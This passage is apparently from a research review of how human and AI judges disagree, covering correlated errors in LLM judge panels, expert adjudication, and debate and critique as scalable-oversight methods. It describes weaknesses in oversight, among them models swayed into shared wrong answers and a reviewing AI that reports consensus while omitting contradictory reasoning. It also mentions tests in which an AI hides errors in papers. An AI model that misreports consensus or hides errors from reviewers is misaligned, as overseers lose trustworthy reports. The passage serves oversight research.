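Here v is the error variance of a single judge across many items, and c is the part of it that judges share. If v is 0.16 and c is 0.04, four judges reduce the error variance to 0.07, rather than the 0.04 they would reach if their errors were independent, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.04. The judges' disagreements reflect only the other 0.12, so the shared part can't be detected from their votes.

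Researchers have measured this effect best in AI judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families label 1,000 ChaosNLI items and counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine chose the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method, which weighs judges by their estimated error rates, did slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

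*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) examines how well a larger panel of AI judges reproduces the spread of human labels. On three language tasks, 32 AI judges did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. The researchers estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help.

ChaosNLI consists of contested items, so some of the "errors" in these studies may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli found only 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. By the same measure, ten people were worth four to six votes. The human figure doesn't show that people share fewer mistakes, because the majority's answer was treated as correct, even if most people had misread the sentence.

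Reviewing only the cases where reviewers disagree won't catch the errors they all make. In the Google study of retinal images, the three specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so they would not have caught a bulge that all three had missed. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement may even mean that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

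To find shared mistakes, the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the same judges, such as an expert who hasn't seen the votes, a search for the original source, or a test that runs the code. These checks are expensive, and most will find nothing. Suppose judges agree on 800 of 1,000 answers and are wrong on 3% of those, while the majority is wrong on 20% of the other 200. An expert will find about 20 errors in 100 contested answers, but only about three in 100 agreed ones. If the aim is to correct as many labels as possible, the expert should start with the contested answers.

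But 24 of the 64 errors in this example are among the agreed answers, and a developer who never checks those answers won't know the errors exist. A random audit can at least put an upper limit on their error rate. If an expert checks 300 agreed answers and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. The developer can find more errors per check by choosing answers that make confident claims the original judges had no way to verify, but a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. An audit also requires an expert who can recognise the errors, and for some tasks nobody can do so reliably.

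### Matching the remedy to the cause

None of these studies compares the three rules on the same items with the same budget. The best use of the money probably depends on why judges disagree, which a few inexpensive checks can help determine.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slips and close calls | Judges reverse their own verdicts on a second look | More judges, or a "tie" button |
| Missing facts | New judges agree more when they have the facts | Context, or a question to the user |
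| An unclear rule | Judges give reasons that rely on different readings of the rule | A rewritten rule with examples |
| Different values | Judges read the item the same way and keep their verdicts | A policy decision |
| A shared mistake | An outside check contradicts verdicts on which judges agreed | An expert audit, then new instructions or different judges |

The developer with 1,000 answers could begin with two judges for each, which uses 2,000 of the 3,000 judgments. If the judges split as often as the HealthBench doctors, about 225 answers will be contested. For 40 of these, the developer could ask both judges to decide again some weeks later and give a reason, which takes 80 judgments. If many reverse themselves, the developer could add two more judges for each contested answer, which takes 450. If the reasons point to a missing fact, it would be better to use those 450 judgments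 on new judges who have the fact. If the judges understand each other and still disagree, the developer can write a policy instead and save the 450. Even if the developer uses the 450, the money left would cover 470 ordinary judgments, which might pay for 100 expert checks of answers on which both judges agreed.

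## Debate and critique on contested tasks

Arguments might resolve a disagreement that extra votes would only measure. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In critique, one model points out flaws in another's answer, and a judge reads both the answer and the critique. Researchers often compare these methods with consultancy, in which a model defends its own answer without an opponent.

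*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reasoning behind debate, which is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge doesn't need to know the answer in advance but must recognise a decisive point when a debater makes it. If two doctors disagree about an AI answer because only one noticed a dangerous dose, a critic can point out that the dose exceeds the official maximum, which should end the disagreement. More generally, debate and critique can help when a judge lacks a fact that one of the models can supply.

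It is much less clear what debate and critique can do about differing values. A debater can explain a joke about religion to someone who misread it, but two people who both understand the joke may still disagree about whether it is offensive. If they did agree after a debate, the developer couldn't easily tell whether they had thought harder or had heard a more persuasive speaker. Debaters also can't show reviewers outcomes that nobody observed. They can cite a trial of faster surgery to bring two reviewers' estimates closer, but the trial can't establish what would have happened to a particular patient.

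Disagreement is resolvable if judges come to agree once they have more information, a clearer rule or a chance to discuss. Doctors and crowdworkers have argued over contested items for much longer than AI models have, so their discussions are a good source of evidence about what makes disagreement resolvable.

### Agreement within a panel and between panels

Krause and colleagues didn't test whether a second panel of retina specialists would have agreed with theirs. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) ran that kind of test in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*. Two separate panels of three radiologists looked for six findings in each of about 1,100 chest X-rays. Within each panel, the radiologists first worked alone, then exchanged anonymous written comments about the images they disagreed on. In 88% of cases, the disagreement ended within two rounds.

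The table shows how well the two panels agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Finding | Two individuals | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
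| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Replacing individual judgments with majority votes raised alpha by 0.14 on average. Discussion then added only about 0.035, nearly all of it on fractures and oedema.

Fractures are easy to miss, but once one radiologist had reported a fracture, the others nearly always accepted it. If the panels had skipped discussion and counted a fracture whenever any of their three radiologists reported one, they would have agreed with each other just as well (0.75). Measurements could also settle disagreements. In one case, a radiologist measured the heart's width against the chest and convinced two colleagues that it was enlarged. Disagreements about how faint a sign can be and still count tended to last longer. Both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung in one image and reached opposite conclusions.

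Klein and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which Hofer and colleagues had doctors review hospital records alone, then discuss them in pairs. The doctors judged whether medical care had caused a patient's abnormal test results and rated the overall quality of care. Discussion raised the reliability of the judgments about cause from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between doctors from different pairs. For overall quality of care, reliability rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs and from 0.14 to 0.17 across pairs.

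The best-known figures from the X-ray study and the record review measure different things, which makes discussion look like a success in the first and a failure in the second. The 88% and the rise from 0.46 to 0.71 describe people who had talked to each other. The rise from 0.36 to 0.40 describes people who had taken part in separate discussions, and the comparable average gain for the X-rays was also about 0.04. On most findings, discussion increased agreement between separate groups of radiologists no more than it did between separate groups of doctors reading records.

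One explanation is that each group settles on its own conventions. One pair of doctors might decide that a low potassium level is the hospital's fault if nobody retested the patient within a day, while another pair allows two days. The doctors within each pair then agree more often, but the pairs disagree with each other as much as before. This could also help explain why Klein and colleagues' committee agreed fairly well with its own earlier verdicts on whether care had caused harm (kappa 0.64), though less well on whether the harm was preventable. Klein and colleagues point out that the same committee held both discussions, unlike the pairs in the earlier study.

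Discussion can also leave a large group divided. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, an average of 49 surgeons and trainees reviewed each of 22 cases. On average, half of them found a problem with the quality of care, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the standard deviation describes variation between cases, two randomly chosen reviewers would disagree about 39% of the time, compared with 50% if they decided by coin toss. Trainees were more likely than senior surgeons to say that a physician had contributed to a problem, so some of the disagreement is related to rank.

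Discussion or debate nearly always raises agreement within a group, whether or not the labels improve. To find out whether the labels have improved, a developer should have two groups argue separately about the same items, then compare their verdicts.

### Which disagreements end

In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) investigated why some disagreements persist. They divided 36 sleep technologists into twelve panels of three. Each panel classified one patient's night of sleep, in 30-second windows, as waking, REM sleep or one of three other stages. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). They then took turns reconsidering the contested windows, citing the official rule and the features of the recording that supported their choice. After all three had done so, 1,667 of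 the contested windows (37%) were still unresolved.

Disagreement was much more likely to last if only some members cited a particular feature, such as the slow brain waves of deep sleep. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that these specific disputes explain lasting disagreement better than the experts' backgrounds do. This is partly circular, because people who end up choosing the same stage will tend to cite the same features. Still, it gives a developer something useful to look for, since whether a wave is present is a narrower question than which stage to choose.

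Some disagreements arose because the experts were viewing the signals differently. The software let each expert filter and rescale them, and panels whose members used different filters were more likely to disagree and to stay divided. In an early trial with three technologists in one room, changing the display sometimes produced agreement without further argument. A developer should check for such differences before paying for a debate, because having everyone use the same display settings is cheaper.

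The findings about people are weaker. Panels with mixed professional credentials resolved more of their disagreements, perhaps because the less qualified members deferred, although the system hid everyone's identity. But each patient had only one panel, and twelve panels are too few to separate the effects of credentials, experience and the patient's illness.

Crowdworkers seem to have trouble with similar disputes. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had some small groups discuss whether a product review was sarcastic, with no formal definition, and others discuss whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place, using official definitions. Groups were less likely to reach agreement if their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. Members of groups that did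 agree mentioned overlooked words, false assumptions and examples that clarified the task.

The vaguer task didn't clearly produce more stubborn disputes, however. Once the researchers accounted for the reasons workers gave for disagreeing, sarcasm disputes were slightly more likely to end in agreement, though this could be chance. It may be more useful to ask why people disagree about a particular review than whether sarcasm is subjective in general. But the workers gave their reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case a matter of taste because they had just failed to agree on it. They could also earn a bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer, which may have encouraged some to give in.

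If groups develop private conventions, it makes sense to have them write the conventions down. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that selects items on which disagreement is the main source of uncertainty. People judge each item independently, compare their criteria, and then write a guideline for similar cases instead of agreeing on a verdict for that item. A developer could give the guideline to a second group that took no part in the discussion. If the second group then agrees with the first on new items, the guideline is useful beyond the group that wrote it.

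### When a critic helps an AI judge

Experiments with AI debate mostly measure whether the judge finds the correct answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic (the same model in a separate role) agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Hidden tests or a hidden solution determined whether it actually was.

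The table compares debate with consultancy. The gain is measured in macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
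| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because it led the judge to reject wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection. For example, a useful critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can try it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

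Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation cautiously because it rests on five pairings, and the three that benefited also had the most capable models. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

Almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message. In the pairings where debate helped, adding the rebuttals left the verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time. A developer who needs one label per answer could therefore use a single independent critique and skip the rest of the debate. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. In that work, larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so progress in AI doesn't necessarily make the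 judge's job easier.

Earlier debate experiments fit the idea that argument can supply a missing fact. In some, debate improved the judge's answers when debaters could quote from a passage the judge hadn't seen. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped less when the judge could also read the passage. Doctors also lacked context in some HealthBench cases, but a debater can't quote a patient's blood pressure if the patient never mentioned it.

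A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model says will score well without checking anything. They instead measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

advantage of truth = log(belief in the true answer when the model argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the model argues for that)

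If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for it, and the false answer 0.6 after hearing the case for that, the truth's advantage is ln(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. On 100 school mathematics questions, debate gave the truth a larger advantage than methods in which the judge heard from only one model. Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that do well on such tests may work only where a true answer is available.

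Disputes about values raise a more basic problem. The first term of the formula requires a true answer, and the condition that Elasky and colleagues propose requires a critic that is right more often than the judge. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, it's unclear what "true" or "right" would mean. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could break a fuzzy judgment into smaller objections that a judge can assess, but they didn't test this.

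### Models that try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues tried a more cooperative method. Two models answer a question, then look for the premise or step on which they differ (the crux). Each may then keep its own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer. The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models initially disagreed and exactly one was right.

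| Share of final answers that were correct | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Cooperation clearly beat debate, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two models was always right, so a judge who chose between them at random would have scored 50%. Cooperation did worse than separate advice for the first pair of models and much better for the second. On average, a developer would have done slightly better by always taking the first answer of the stronger model in each pair. To do that, the developer would need to know which model is stronger, which they can find out on questions with known answers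 but less easily on contested ones.

The judge also rarely had to settle a disagreement, because the two models ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases. One judge that was checked accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Nearly all of its mistakes therefore came when the models had agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway, since 36% of its recorded decisions were switches from the right answer to the wrong one. The method also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth.

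Models can report agreement even when their reasons conflict. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three AI "doctors" who examined a question about an asymmetrical skull. Two took one sign to mean that a bone had rotated to the right, and the third took the same sign to mean it had rotated to the left. All three chose answer F. A reviewing model then reported that every analysis supported F and didn't mention the contradiction. The correct answer was A. The written reasons showed that at least one doctor's reasoning had to be wrong, but a person who saw only the three matching votes would have had no reason to look further.

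### Splitting a fuzzy task into parts

Many oversight proposals try to divide a hard judgment into easier ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examine this idea in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper on using AI to do safety research. They point out that some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't write a rule for it. The danger comes from tasks that people systematically misjudge, because training then rewards mistakes they don't notice.

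Splitting a contested task into smaller questions helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and for safety research nobody yet knows how often they do. For example, if researchers want to know whether a new model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, one smaller question might be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new one, but experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, while in practice some parts will still be fuzzy.

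Splitting a task into parts may help only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose judges get the overall question right 70% of the time. If the task splits into three parts, judges make independent mistakes, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, they need to be right about 89% of the time on each part to match that. At 85% per part, they would get all three right only 61% of the time. Debate can avoid this buildup of errors if the debaters identify the one part on which the answer depends, since the judge then has to decide only that part. It won't help if experts disagree about that part.

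Combining the parts is also difficult because their uncertainties may be linked. Suppose a safe model always passes each of ten experiments, and a dangerous model passes each one half the time. If the experiments are independent, ten passes are about 1,000 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and that any model would pass them, ten passes are only about ten times as likely from a safe model. A reviewer who treats the experiments as independent will then be far too confident, even if every individual result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing debate methods don't deal with this satisfactorily.

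One proposal is to test oversight methods on substitute tasks whose answers researchers already know. Some would be tasks that only specialists can judge reliably. Researchers could give non-specialists a debate or another aid and measure how much closer they come to the specialists' verdict. Other tests would use research questions that scientists settled after the AI model's training data ended. In a third kind, one team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.

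These tests would show whether a method helps people catch flaws they would otherwise miss. They would be less informative about contested items, because they rely on specialists who agree or on questions that later evidence settled. A debate might help a novice judge a drug dose as well as a doctor does without helping two doctors agree on how cautious an answer should be. To test whether debate reduces such disagreement, researchers could choose items on which specialists disagree, give separate groups of specialists separate debates, and check whether the groups' judgments move closer together.

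### Clearer criteria and the wrong kind of agreement

Another way to settle a dispute is to rewrite the criterion that caused it. In the October 2026 study *Agreement Without Alignment*, an AI editor that saw no human ratings rewrote the criteria that most divided five AI judges from three companies. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the disagreement helped to locate unclear wording.

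The AI judges' rankings came no closer to the human experts'. The correlation between them changed by −0.007, and the data are consistent with a change anywhere from about −0.04 to +0.02. On a set of chat replies, agreement among the AI judges (alpha) rose by only 0.027, too little to count under rules the researchers had set in advance. On HealthBench it didn't rise at all, perhaps because the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the tested items.

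The likely reason is that an unclear criterion has several possible readings, and the editor can't know which one people had in mind. Suppose a criterion says that a summary should include "the important points", and some judges count a politician's apology as important while others don't. If the editor rewrites the criterion to exclude apologies, the AI judges will agree, but on the wrong reading if most human readers wanted the apology. The editor and three of the five judges also came from the same company's family of models, which may have helped those judges interpret the new wording alike.

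Some of the judges' errors were unrelated to values or missing facts. One HealthBench criterion is met only if an answer does not ask the user for more information. One AI judge, given an answer consisting only of questions, correctly explained that the answer failed this criterion but then recorded the criterion as met. A person who read the explanation could have corrected the verdict immediately.

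The study recommends using disagreement between AI judges to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. For the summaries, a developer could show people pairs that differ only in whether they mention the apology. If most people prefer the same version, the developer can write that preference into the criterion. If they are split, readers really do want different things, and having an AI editor reword the criterion more clearly would have hidden that.
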